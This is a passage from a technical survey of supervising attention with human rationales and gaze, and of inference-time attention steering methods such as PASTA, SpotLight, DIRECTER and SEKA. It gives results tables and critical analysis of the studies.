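The final classifier needs no rationales once it is trained. For hotels, the system learned the conversion entirely from beer reviews. An additional loss made its representations of beer and hotel reviews hard to tell apart, so that the conversion would also work on hotel reviews.

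The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over three aspects of each product. All four classifiers started from the same pretrained encoder.

| Attention target | Beer reviews | Hotel reviews |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4 | 84.9 |
| Human rationales | 75.4 | 85.2 |
| Converted rationales | 77.6 | 88.4 |
| Oracle attention | 78.0 | 90.0 |

On hotel reviews, copying the rationales directly was hardly better than using no target, while the converted rationales gave most of the improvement that the oracle did. The last three rows all add the same kind of loss on attention, so the differences between them must come from the targets.

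In one hotel review, a person marked the whole clause "not the cleanest rooms but bed was clean and so was bathroom" as the rationale for cleanliness. The conversion put most of the weight on "clean", "cleanest", "rooms" and "bathroom". Converted rationales were closer to oracle attention than human rationales were, with an average cosine distance of 0.24 to 0.31 compared with 0.52 to 0.59. A cosine distance of 0 means that two vectors point in the same direction.

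Without rationales, a classifier needed 800, 3,100 and 1,900 labeled hotel reviews to match the system's accuracy on the three aspects. Marking a rationale roughly doubles the work of labeling an example, so labeling 200 reviews with rationales takes about as much work as labeling 400 without. This apparently large saving depends on already having the labeled beer reviews and thousands of unlabeled hotel reviews.

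"Good" attention in this work means attention that helps a classifier learn. The oracle's weights come from an ordinary recurrent model, so they may be as unfaithful as those Jain and Wallace studied. Bao and colleagues did not test whether they are.

### Accuracy and robustness

Zhong and colleagues used two datasets. MPQA consists mostly of news text labeled as positive, neutral or negative. GFBF contains sentences in which one thing is good or bad for another, such as "Socialized medicine will hurt Medicare". They compared attention supervision with using the same annotations to train the model to predict the marked words as a second task. The figures are accuracy in percent on pairs that have a relation.

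| Training | MPQA | GFBF |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 62.4 | 80.4 |
| Labels, with rationales as a second task | 63.0 | 85.1 |
| Labels, with attention trained on rationales | 68.7 | 88.7 |

On held-out test data, attention supervision raised accuracy by 7.9 and 9.2 points. The annotations helped more as attention targets than as prediction targets. A few rationales gave part of the benefit, with 100 of them (4% of the total) adding about 2.5 points on MPQA. But rationales couldn't replace ordinary labels. A model trained on 200 examples, all with rationales, did worse than one trained on the full training set with rationales for only 50 to 100 examples.

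The gain in accuracy from human rationales can also be too small to be sure of. Strout, Zhang and Mooney (2019) report in *Do Human Rationales Improve Machine Explanations?* that rationales raised accuracy on movie reviews from 88.5% to 90.0%, a difference of three reviews in a test set of 200.

Another possible benefit is robustness, because a model that attends to the words people consider relevant may rely less on accidental patterns in its training data. Models often learn such patterns in language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. In *Supervising Model Attention with Human Explanations for Robust Natural Language Inference*, Stacey, Belinkov and Rei (2022) trained models to attend more to the words that people used when they explained the right answer in writing. This improved performance on the original dataset and on other language inference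 datasets, and the models gave less attention to punctuation and common function words. The improvement on other datasets matters more, since a model that had learned only the quirks of one dataset would not be expected to show it.

*HateXplain* (Mathew, Saha and colleagues, 2021) is a dataset of social media posts in which annotators marked the words that made a post hateful or offensive. A hate speech detector may learn to treat any mention of a minority group as hateful, and models trained with these rationales showed less of this bias. But the models that classified posts best did not necessarily score well on plausibility and faithfulness, so these need to be measured separately from accuracy and bias.

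### Explanations that people prefer

Strout and colleagues tested whether rationales lead to explanations that people find more convincing. Both models turn each sentence of a movie review into a vector and then compute a weighted sum of the sentence vectors. One model learns the weights in the ordinary way, while the other uses the predicted probability that a person would mark the sentence as a rationale. Crowd workers saw two copies of a review, each with one model's three highest-weighted sentences highlighted, and chose the copy whose highlights better supported the classification. The study used 166 reviews that both models had classified correctly.

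The workers preferred the explanations from the model trained on rationales for 43.5% of reviews and those from the ordinary model for 20.5%, and they rated the two as equal for the rest. They still preferred the ordinary model's explanations to three random sentences, by 57.2% to 15.7%. In the examples that Strout and colleagues show, the ordinary model tended to highlight sentences about the plot, while the model trained on rationales highlighted opinions, such as "the performances are absolutely breathtaking".

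This is good evidence of greater plausibility. The second model learned to produce something close to that, since its weights predict which sentences people would mark. The experiment did not test whether the highlighted sentences influenced the classification more.

On reviews that both models got wrong, the model trained on rationales tended to highlight sentences that supported its wrong answer, while the ordinary model highlighted more sentences that supported the right one. Strout and colleagues warn that they had too few cases to draw a conclusion. If the pattern is real, the rationale-trained model's mistakes would be harder to notice because its explanations are more plausible.

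### Plausible attention that isn't faithful

Zhong and colleagues tested both plausibility and faithfulness. To test plausibility on MPQA, they showed crowd workers heatmaps from the ordinary model and from the model with trained attention, for examples that both models classified correctly. In about 700 comparisons, workers preferred the trained attention 34.7% of the time and the ordinary attention 18.0% of the time, and the other 47.3% were draws. Workers considered the heatmap sensible in 93.3% of cases for the trained attention and 87.9% for the ordinary attention.

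To test faithfulness, Zhong and colleagues masked each word in turn and treated the word whose masking most reduced the model's confidence as the most influential. They then measured how hard it is to find that word from the attention weights alone. One measure is the number of words that must be checked to reach it, starting from the highest weight. The other is the total weight on the words ranked above it. If the weights are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, and the third word is the most influential, finding it takes three checks, and the two words ranked above it have a total weight of 0.910.

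On GFBF, training on rationales made attention much more faithful by both measures. These figures are for correct predictions:

| Attention on GFBF | Words to check | Weight ranked above |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8.46 | 0.78 |
| Trained with 100 rationales | 2.06 | 0.12 |
| Trained with all rationales | 2.02 | 0.10 |

On MPQA, the same test showed that the trained attention, which people preferred, was a poor guide to what the model relied on. Finding the most influential word took 16.98 checks on average, and the words ranked above it held 0.688 of the attention weight. Zhong and colleagues report that this is worse than checking words in a random order, for which they expect a weight of 0.5.

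The chance figure of 0.5 is right for nearly equal weights but too low for concentrated ones. With weights of 0.90, 0.06 and 0.04, an influential word chosen at random has an average of (0 + 0.90 + 0.96)/3 = 0.62 of the weight above it. A value of 0.688 could therefore mean that attention was unrelated to influence rather than systematically wrong. The same applies to the 0.78 for ordinary attention on GFBF, which Zhong and colleagues take as evidence that it is systematically misdirected. A random order would take 8.5 checks in a sentence of 16 words and more in a longer one, so 8.46 may even be better than chance.

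They also give no faithfulness figures for ordinary attention on MPQA. Training on rationales didn't make attention faithful there, but without those figures we can't tell whether it made attention less faithful.

Attention can be both plausible and unfaithful because the two tests measure different things. The crowd workers compared the shaded words with their own reading of the sentence, without seeing how the model used those words. The attention loss also depends only on where the weight falls. Even if "dissatisfaction" gets most of the weight, as an annotator would want, the recurrent encoder may have mixed so much of the other words into that word's hidden state that the prediction depends mainly on them.

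Zhong and colleagues suspect the annotations instead. Rationales in MPQA average more than four words, some of them unnecessary, such as "over" in "dissatisfaction over". Those in GFBF average fewer than two. Long rationales would make the target less precise, but they can't be the whole explanation. If the influential word were usually in the rationale and attention followed the target, finding it would take about four checks, not 17. Either the influential word was often outside the rationale, or attention often missed the rationale in new sentences.

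The measure itself may also be partly responsible, because when a text repeats its evidence, the word ranked most influential may be almost arbitrary. This is probably less of a problem on GFBF, where a single verb such as "hurt" often decides the label. Still, both datasets support the conclusion that a developer who trains attention on rationales has to test whether that attention is faithful on the particular task.

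### Where people and models look in images

In an early comparison of human and model attention, Das and colleagues (2016) had people sharpen the parts of a blurred image they needed to answer a question. The models' attention maps differed considerably from the human ones. Chen and colleagues point out that choosing areas to sharpen may not reflect where people naturally look. In a project that began with *AiR* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2020), they instead tracked the eyes of 20 people, who read a question, saw the image for three seconds and then answered.

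The questions came from GQA, a dataset that breaks each question into steps. To answer "Is there a bag to the left of the girl that is wearing jeans?", one has to find the jeans, then the girl, then the bag. Chen and colleagues measured how much attention fell on the objects needed at each step, in standard deviations above the average for the image, so a score of 0 means average attention. They compared people with models that attend to objects found by a detector and models that attend to the cells of a grid.

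| Attention | Finding an object | Comparing objects | Reading off an attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who answered correctly | 2.95 | 2.72 | 4.17 |
| People who answered incorrectly | 1.98 | 1.86 | 2.03 |
| Model, detected objects | 1.59 | 1.20 | 3.24 |
| Model, grid cells | 0.15 | −0.11 | 0.73 |

Attention to the right objects correlated with correct answers. The object-based model has an advantage on this measure because its detector restricts its attention to objects. But it answered only 29% of attribute questions correctly, even though its attention was most accurate on that type. It may have attended to the right object but failed to recognize its color or material.

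People also followed the order of the steps more closely than models did. In the first second, they tended to look near the center of the image. They then looked at the objects for the early steps, and those who went on to answer correctly next looked at the objects for the later steps. Models that attend several times tended to attend to the objects for the final steps from the start.

Chen and colleagues also tested whether a model's answers depend on its attention by replacing the attention weights of a trained model without retraining it. Random weights lowered accuracy by 7.4 points, and weights on the correct objects raised it by 8.0. The answers therefore depend on the weights, and better weights would improve accuracy. This test does not show whether training on human targets produces better weights.

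### Relevant and irrelevant image targets

Chen and colleagues trained attention on the objects needed at each step, taken from GQA's annotations rather than the gaze recordings. Their method, AiR-M, has the model predict each step's operation, such as "find" or "compare", and an attention map for that step. They compared it with a method by Qiao and colleagues (2018) that uses human-like attention maps as the target. All results are for the same question-answering model.

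| Training | Accuracy on GQA (%) |
|---|---|
| No attention target | 51.31 |
| Human-like attention maps | 49.96 |
| Relevant objects, without predicting operations | 50.33 |
| Predicting operations, without an attention target | 50.01 |
| Operations, with one attention target for the whole question | 52.84 |
| Operations, with an attention target for each step (AiR-M) | 53.46 |

Training on human-like maps lowered accuracy. It also lowered the attention score for finding objects from 1.80 to 0.64, so the model attended less to the relevant objects. This may be because a single map has to cover everything a person looked at, which spreads the weight widely. Training on relevant objects helped only when the model also learned the operations, so AiR-M does not show that attention targets are enough on their own.

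Chen and colleagues also penalized attention weight on objects that other questions about the same image often mention but the current question doesn't need. Compared with training on relevant targets alone, this raised accuracy from 52.96% to 53.74% and the overall attention score from 1.74 to 2.02.

Accuracy can improve even if the training target is meaningless. *A Negative Case Analysis of Visual Grounding Methods for VQA* (Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan, 2020) examined methods that had used human attention maps to improve answers to questions about images. These methods mostly adjusted a gradient-based measure of each region's importance, not the attention weights, but the reasoning is the same as for supervising attention. The benchmark's most common answers differ between training and test, so a model that memorizes the common training answers does badly.

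Shrestha and colleagues replaced the human maps with random or irrelevant regions and got similar gains. They concluded that the additional loss helped mainly by keeping the models from memorizing common answers, rather than by improving their use of the image. A simpler penalty that needed no human annotations worked nearly as well.

The choice of target can still matter. On GQA, where the answers were balanced to reduce such shortcuts, human-like maps lowered accuracy while other targets raised it. Bao and colleagues also found large differences between targets with the same kind of loss. But neither Zhong and colleagues nor Strout and colleagues report tests with irrelevant rationales, so some of their accuracy gains could come from the extra loss constraining training.

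### Gaze as reasoning steps

Current models that answer questions about images often write out their reasoning first, and gaze can be used to train them to write it. In *Learning Grounded Reasoning from Human Gaze*, Sarch, Campbell and colleagues (2026) recorded 7,109 trials in which people read charts, counted objects or searched crowded images. They gave a model with 122 billion parameters the image, the question and a list of the person's fixations, and had it write a solution in which each step refers to a point in the image. After discarding faulty solutions, they trained a model with 8 billion parameters to write similar ones. They used no loss on attention weights, so gaze affected only the text and coordinates that the smaller model learned to produce.

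They varied how the large model could use the fixations. Accuracy is averaged over six benchmarks and measured twice, first after training on the written solutions and then after reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct answers and didn't use gaze. Gaze alignment, measured before reinforcement learning, is how well the model's points predict human fixations. A value of 1 bit means the points make a typical fixation twice as likely as an even spread over the image would. Half of the human data predicted the other half with 1.97 bits.

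| Use of fixations | Accuracy (%) | After reinforcement learning (%) | Gaze alignment (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.2 | 68.8 | 0.71 |
| As suggestions, with other points allowed | 65.3 | 68.8 | 0.84 |
| Only a selected subset | 62.8 | 67.3 | 0.82 |
| A step for every fixation | 55.9 | 65.3 | 1.04 |
| A step for every fixation, taken from other examples | 55.8 | not tested | 0.01 |

Training on selected fixations worked much better than training on all of them. People look back at things they have forgotten and check objects that turn out to be irrelevant, but a model with the whole image available may not need to do either. After reinforcement learning, the model trained on every fixation often returned to earlier points, which could confuse it and make it repeat steps. Its answers were worse even though it had the highest gaze alignment before reinforcement learning.

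The last row is a control with irrelevant targets. When every fixation needed a step, the person's own fixations gave no better accuracy than fixations from other examples, although gaze alignment almost disappeared with the irrelevant ones. Sarch and colleagues did not run this control for the version that treats fixations as suggestions, where the large model could ignore misleading ones. That version beat no gaze by 1.1 points, but the advantage disappeared after reinforcement learning.

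Gaze training still had a lasting effect on where the model pointed. After reinforcement learning, 84.1% of its points were on or near the object that the step described, compared with 79.8% for the model trained without gaze. A language model made these judgments, and two people who checked a sample agreed with it in 87% to 90% of cases. The model's reasoning is therefore easier to check against the image. But a correct point doesn't prove that the answer depended on that part of the image, and neither the points nor the gaze alignment measures the model's internal attention. Researchers could test for dependence by covering that part and seeing whether the answer changes.

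## Steering attention in a trained model

Attention steering changes a trained model's attention scores or weights while it runs, without changing its parameters. The user marks some tokens, and a program makes the attention layers give them more weight. This suits someone who only wants the model to follow one instruction more closely, or to use one passage in a long prompt, because training would change the model for every later prompt.

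### Adding to a score

Suppose the program adds a number δ to the score of token i and leaves the other scores alone. In the softmax, exp(eᵢ) becomes exp(eᵢ + δ) = exp(δ) × exp(eᵢ). The softmax divides every token by the same total, which cancels when we compare two weights. The marked token's odds against any unmarked token j are therefore

αᵢ′ / αⱼ′ = exp(δ) × αᵢ / αⱼ

In the three-token example, the scores are 2, 1 and 0. Adding δ = 2 to the third token's score changes the scores to 2, 1 and 2, and the weights from (0.665, 0.245, 0.090) to (0.422, 0.155, 0.422). The ratio of the third token's weight to the first's rises from 0.135 to 1, a factor of exp(2) = 7.389. The ratio between the two unmarked tokens' weights stays the same.

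Scaling down the unmarked weights gives the same result. Multiplying them by exp(−2) = 0.135 turns the three weights into 0.090, 0.033 and 0.090, which sum to 0.213. Dividing by that sum gives 0.422, 0.155 and 0.422. For this reason, *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) treats the two operations as interchangeable.

The effect depends on how much weight the marked tokens had before. If they held a share s, their new share is

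s′ = s exp(δ) / (1 − s + s exp(δ))

With δ = 2, a share of 0.01 becomes 0.069, almost seven times as large, while a share of 0.9 only rises to 0.985.

### PASTA

The best-known steering method is PASTA. *Tell Your Model Where to Attend* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2023) tested it on two base models, LLaMA-7B and GPT-J. In selected heads, PASTA multiplies the weight of every unmarked token by 0.01, then rescales the weights to sum to 1. *Model Tells Itself Where to Attend* (2024) rewrites this as adding a constant to the marked tokens' scores, in this case ln 100, or about 4.6. Marking the third token in the example would give weights of (0.067, 0.025, 0.908).

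Zhang and colleagues advise against a factor of zero, because the steered heads would then put no weight on the rest of the prompt. They also chose not to add a constant to the weights themselves. If two marked tokens have weights of 0.04 and 0.01, scaling preserves their four-to-one ratio, but adding 1 to each makes them almost equal.

The researchers selected heads by steering one at a time on 1,000 training examples from each of four tasks. They ranked the heads by performance on each task and kept those near the top of every ranking. For LLaMA-7B, this left between 25 and 86 of 1,024 heads, depending on the cutoff. Testing every head on all 4,000 examples takes about four million runs, but this only needs to be done once per model.

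Two of the tasks were about following an instruction at the end of a biography. The model had to give the person's occupation in JSON, a format that programs can read, or replace "he" and "she" with "they". In another, it had to name the occupation, with the most informative sentence marked. In the last, the prompt gave an old fact and a new one, and the test was whether the model considered the new one more likely. These are the results for LLaMA-7B, in percent:

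| Method | Valid JSON | Right occupation in JSON | Pronouns changed | Occupation named | New fact preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 60.0 | 54.9 | 71.8 | 87.4 | 58.5 |
| Asterisks around the marked text | 18.6 | 12.7 | 39.1 | 90.6 | 57.7 |
| Three worked examples in the prompt | 84.9 | 73.6 | 59.1 | 88.8 | 87.5 |
| PASTA, heads selected on the other tasks | 88.2 | 49.1 | 83.7 | 93.5 | 98.8 |
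| PASTA, heads selected on all four tasks | 96.6 | 85.1 | 96.4 | 95.3 | 99.6 |

Zhang and colleagues report an average gain of 22 points over worked examples when heads are selected partly on the task being tested, and 12 points when they are selected only on the other tasks. With heads selected on the other tasks, the model produced valid JSON more often than with a plain prompt but put the right occupation in it less often. Even with heads selected on all four tasks, GPT-J gave the right occupation in only 18.6% of its answers, compared with 25.1% for the plain prompt, although 91.5% of its answers were valid JSON.

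Rewording the instruction without using PASTA gave slightly more than half of the gain that PASTA gave on the original prompt. Averaged over both models and the two instruction tasks, the plain prompt scored 47.9 with the original wording and 67.1 when the same request was reworded. With PASTA, the scores were 83.5 and 86.9, so PASTA still added about 20 points to the reworded prompt.

### Adjusting the strength

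PASTA applies the same factor even when the model already attends to the marked text. Venkateswaran and Contractor (2025), in *Spotlight Your Instructions*, introduced SpotLight, which sets a target share ψ for the marked tokens. It only acts on a head when their share s is below the target, and it then adds

δ = ln(ψ / s)

The SpotLight experiments used a target of 0.1. If an instruction has 0.02 of the attention weight, δ is ln 5 ≈ 1.61 and the new share is 0.093, slightly below the target because softmax rescales the weights to sum to 1. SpotLight steers every head in every layer, so it doesn't need a search for which heads to steer.

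Venkateswaran and Contractor tested seven models with 3 to 72 billion parameters on IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, such as writing more than 400 words. On average, the models followed every instruction in 43.0% of prompts without steering, 43.9% with PASTA and 50.7% with SpotLight. They report SpotLight's average improvement as 26%, but that is the figure for the smallest model. The average across all seven models is 18%.

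SpotLight also roughly halved the loss of accuracy over five-turn conversations, from 18.2% to 9.3%. On HotpotQA, where each question requires facts from two of ten paragraphs, the share of exact answers rose from 50.4% to 54.7%. The researchers marked the supporting facts for this test, so a user would have to know in advance which sentences contain the answer.

Kang and Kim (2026), in *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection*, found that both methods can oversteer, meaning the model follows the marked instruction but does worse on the task. One version of SpotLight gave 98.8% of its answers to math problems in the requested format, but only 38.0% of the answers were right, compared with 82.7% for the plain prompt.

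Their own method, DIRECTER, multiplies the keys of the marked tokens by a factor larger than 1. This multiplies their scores by the same factor, so it has a different effect from adding δ. A score of 2 rises, a score of 0 doesn't change, and a negative score falls further.

DIRECTER limits oversteering by checking each word against the unsteered model:

1. The model computes the next token's probabilities without steering.
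2. It computes them again with steering in all layers.
3. It accepts the steered result if the new top token already had at least a set fraction of the original top token's probability. With a fraction of 0.5 and an original top probability of 0.6, the new token needs at least 0.3.
4. Otherwise it steers only the more sensitive half of the layers and tries again. If no attempt passes, it uses the unsteered result.

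Steering can therefore change a word only where the unsteered model was already uncertain. The table gives Kang and Kim's scores in percent. They tested two versions each of PASTA and SpotLight, and the table shows the version of each with the higher average.

| Method | IFEval prompts | Several long documents | Math, right format | Math, right answer | Average of all seven scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
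| Plain prompt | 73.5 | 40.9 | 79.2 | 82.7 | 70.0 |
| Asterisks | 75.3 | 44.9 | 83.1 | 82.9 | 71.4 |
| Worked examples | 74.8 | 42.2 | 98.9 | 87.1 | 71.2 |
| PASTA | 76.5 | 47.8 | 98.9 | 62.7 | 71.0 |
| SpotLight | 76.3 | 38.8 | 95.4 | 78.7 | 72.1 |
| DIRECTER | 78.8 | 51.7 | 99.1 | 86.9 | 76.5 |

The two older methods were hardly better on average than putting asterisks around the instruction. DIRECTER beat asterisks by 5.1 points, although worked examples did just as well as DIRECTER on the math problems. DIRECTER also slowed generation by about 16%.

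Which text is relevant can also change while a model reasons. *Attention-Aligned Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2025) therefore selects which tokens to steer attention towards, and how strongly, as the reasoning proceeds. This did better than the same reasoning method without steering on every benchmark tested.

### Steering through the keys

PASTA needs the full table of attention weights, so it doesn't work with FlashAttention. Li, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Attention Steering for Prompt Highlighting*, avoid this problem by changing the marked tokens' keys before the layer computes any scores. In simplified form, their method, SEKA, replaces each key k with

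k′ = k + g P k

The matrix P keeps only the part of the key that lies in certain directions, and g sets how strongly that part is added to the key. The token's score becomes q·k/√d + g (q·Pk)/√d, where the second term acts as a bias that depends on the query. Li and colleagues find the directions by comparing a passage's keys when the question is about that passage with its keys when the question is about something else.

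On prompts averaging 4,362 tokens, an 8-billion-parameter model took 0.55 seconds per prompt without steering, 0.58 with SEKA and 1.58 with PASTA. When the model processed ten prompts at once, PASTA raised peak memory from 27.6 to 50.8 gigabytes, while SEKA barely increased it.

Li and colleagues used three of PASTA's four tasks, with a stricter score for changing pronouns. These results are from two of their five models:

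| Task and model | Plain prompt | Asterisks | PASTA | SEKA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New fact preferred, Qwen3-14B | 37.6 | 45.5 | 76.8 | 98.9 |
| Occupation named, Qwen3-14B | 85.2 | 90.9 | 88.5 | 90.3 |
| Pronouns changed, Qwen3-14B | 98.4 | 98.9 | 91.0 | 98.7 |
| Pronouns changed, Gemma3-4B | 41.3 | 38.9 | 67.4 | 81.5 |

Marking text with asterisks sharply lowered LLaMA-7B's scores on the instruction tasks in 2023, but on Qwen3-14B it worked slightly better than SEKA for two of the three tasks. Steering is more useful when a model doesn't respond to asterisks, as with Gemma3-4B, or when the prompt contains conflicting facts. But the large gains on conflicting facts are weak evidence for the value of the learned directions, because Qwen3-14B still preferred the new fact 95.3% of the time with random directions and no selection of heads. The same setup lowered the smaller Qwen3-4B's pronoun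 score from 93.1 to 42.0.

To test steering on long contexts, Li and colleagues gave models 30 passages, only one of which contained the answer. Models tend to do worse when that passage is in the middle. Steering towards roughly the middle 20 passages improved answers in those cases, and with a suitable number of heads it did so without much loss when the passage was at either end. Steering towards all 30 slightly worsened the problem, and PASTA generally did worse than no steering. Steering towards the middle compensates for the models' usual bias, so the user doesn't need to know which passage has the answer.

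*PRISM-Δ* (2026) changes the values as well as the keys, and gives each head its own strength instead of switching it on or off.

### Which heads to steer

Zhang and colleagues found that steering all of LLaMA-7B's heads on the JSON task did worse than not steering. They recommend steering 50 to 150 heads. With more, the model followed the instruction more closely at first, but its answers became less accurate and less fluent.

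Attention sinks may be one reason. Suppose an idle head gives 0.95 of its weight to a sink with a value vector near zero, 0.01 to a marked token and 0.04 to the rest. PASTA's factor of 0.01 would raise the marked token's share to 0.50, so a head that had added almost nothing would now add half of that token's value vector. SpotLight would raise the share only to 0.092. This may be why SpotLight can steer every head and still improve the results, although none of these studies tested the explanation directly.

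Researchers who steer only some heads have tried several ways to select them, most of them cheaper than PASTA's search:

| Method | What determines the selection | What it leaves uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| PASTA | Task performance when the program steers that head | Whether heads that help separately also help together |
| SEKA | How far a passage's keys move when the question becomes relevant to it | Whether the head passes on anything useful |
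| Code-understanding method | How much the head already attends to relevant parts of the prompt | The same |
| Fact-checking method | How much the model's uncertainty changes without the head | Whether more attention to the marked text would help |

*Post-Hoc Attention Steering of Large Language Models for Robust Code Understanding* (2026) measures each head's attention just before the first word of the answer, because the model's own output takes up more of the attention later. The long-context method *DySCO* similarly relies on heads that attend from the question to the relevant text.

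Sun used the fact-checking method, ablating each head on 300 examples from each dataset and then steering the 100 heads with the largest effect. The measure doesn't distinguish increases in the model's certainty from decreases, so the selected heads may include some that work against the right answer.

### A bias towards function words

In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (July 2026) tested whether increasing attention to function words (here articles, ten common prepositions and punctuation marks) helps a model use earlier text. In the models they measured, the average attention weight on a token 80 positions back was 82% to 92% lower than on one five positions back. They suspected that function words relay context across this distance.

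They added δ to the score of every function word, in all heads and layers, with values of 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 2. They first checked that attention moved. With δ = 2, the average weight on function words five positions back rose by 16% in OPT-1.3B and 24% in LLaMA-3.2-1B. They then measured the effect at different distances, in percentage points, with positive numbers for improvement:

| Model | Parameters | Random seeds | Effect of the bias |
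|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 124 million | 10 | None; the best change was +0.33 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 1.24 billion | 2 | None |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 3.21 billion | 2 | Harm with every δ; the worst was −5.03, at 10 tokens |
| OPT-1.3B | 1.32 billion | 5 | Mixed; +2.82 at 15 tokens, −1.53 at 40, about zero overall |

Dangal and Shakya conclude that average attention mostly reflects what a model is doing and doesn't control how well it uses context. Their experiments show that a simple bias can shift attention without a reliable benefit, but there are several reasons for caution.

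All four are small base models, and the texts were Wikipedia passages of at most 512 tokens. Two seeds are too few to establish harm in LLaMA-3.2-3B. The worst result for that model came from the weakest bias, which multiplies the odds by only 1.1, so it may well be noise. Dangal and Shakya checked the change in attention only at a distance of five tokens, but most of the distances they tested for effects were longer. They acknowledge that an attention sink could have absorbed the bias there. The paper also reports the effects as changes in "degradation", a term it defines by formula only for attention weights, so the behavioral measure is unclear.

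The rise in attention is oddly small. If function words had 35% of a head's weight, a bias of 2 should more than double their share, to 80%. A rise of only 24% would mean that function words already had about 78%. The average may have included other words, whose weights fell. The starting averages (0.0113 and 0.0112) are close to the paper's figures for all tokens at that distance (0.0113 and 0.0110). The bias may therefore have increased attention to function words by more than the reported 16–24%.

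In a separate experiment, Dangal and Shakya inserted commas near clause boundaries. In GPT-2, at a distance of 80 tokens, this lowered the probability of the target word by 0.007, while inserting random content words lowered it by 0.029. They argue that a new comma adds a hidden state that can collect information from the context, whereas the bias only redirects attention to existing hidden states. But they inserted the content words at random positions, where any insertion might lower the probability more, so the comparison isn't a clean test of their explanation. A bias applied in every layer also changes the hidden states in later layers.

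Dangal and Shakya also asked the models to recall one of four similar facts. At 80 tokens, OPT-1.3B ranked the right name first in 84.0% of trials, LLaMA-3.2-1B in 58.5% and GPT-2 in 10.0%, with chance at about 25%. Recall was worse in the models whose attention fell further (82% in OPT-1.3B, 90% in LLaMA-3.2-1B and 92% in GPT-2). The decline in attention would predict this order, although Dangal and Shakya say that the results for OPT-1.3B and LLaMA-3.2-1B run opposite to it. Three models that differ in many other ways can't establish that the decline causes poor recall, but the results are no evidence against it.

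The bias experiment is more relevant to steering all heads than to steering selected ones. A uniform bias also changes heads that have nothing to do with function words. It may help in some heads and do harm in others, and an average over all heads would not show this. PASTA's results differed widely between heads of the same model, and its overall gain came from steering only a minority of them. SpotLight shows that steering every head can work, but it marks an instruction that the model needs for the task and raises that instruction's share of the attention weight only to a modest level. Dangal and Shakya marked every function word, whether or not it was relevant to the prediction. They list biases for particular heads or layers among future experiments.
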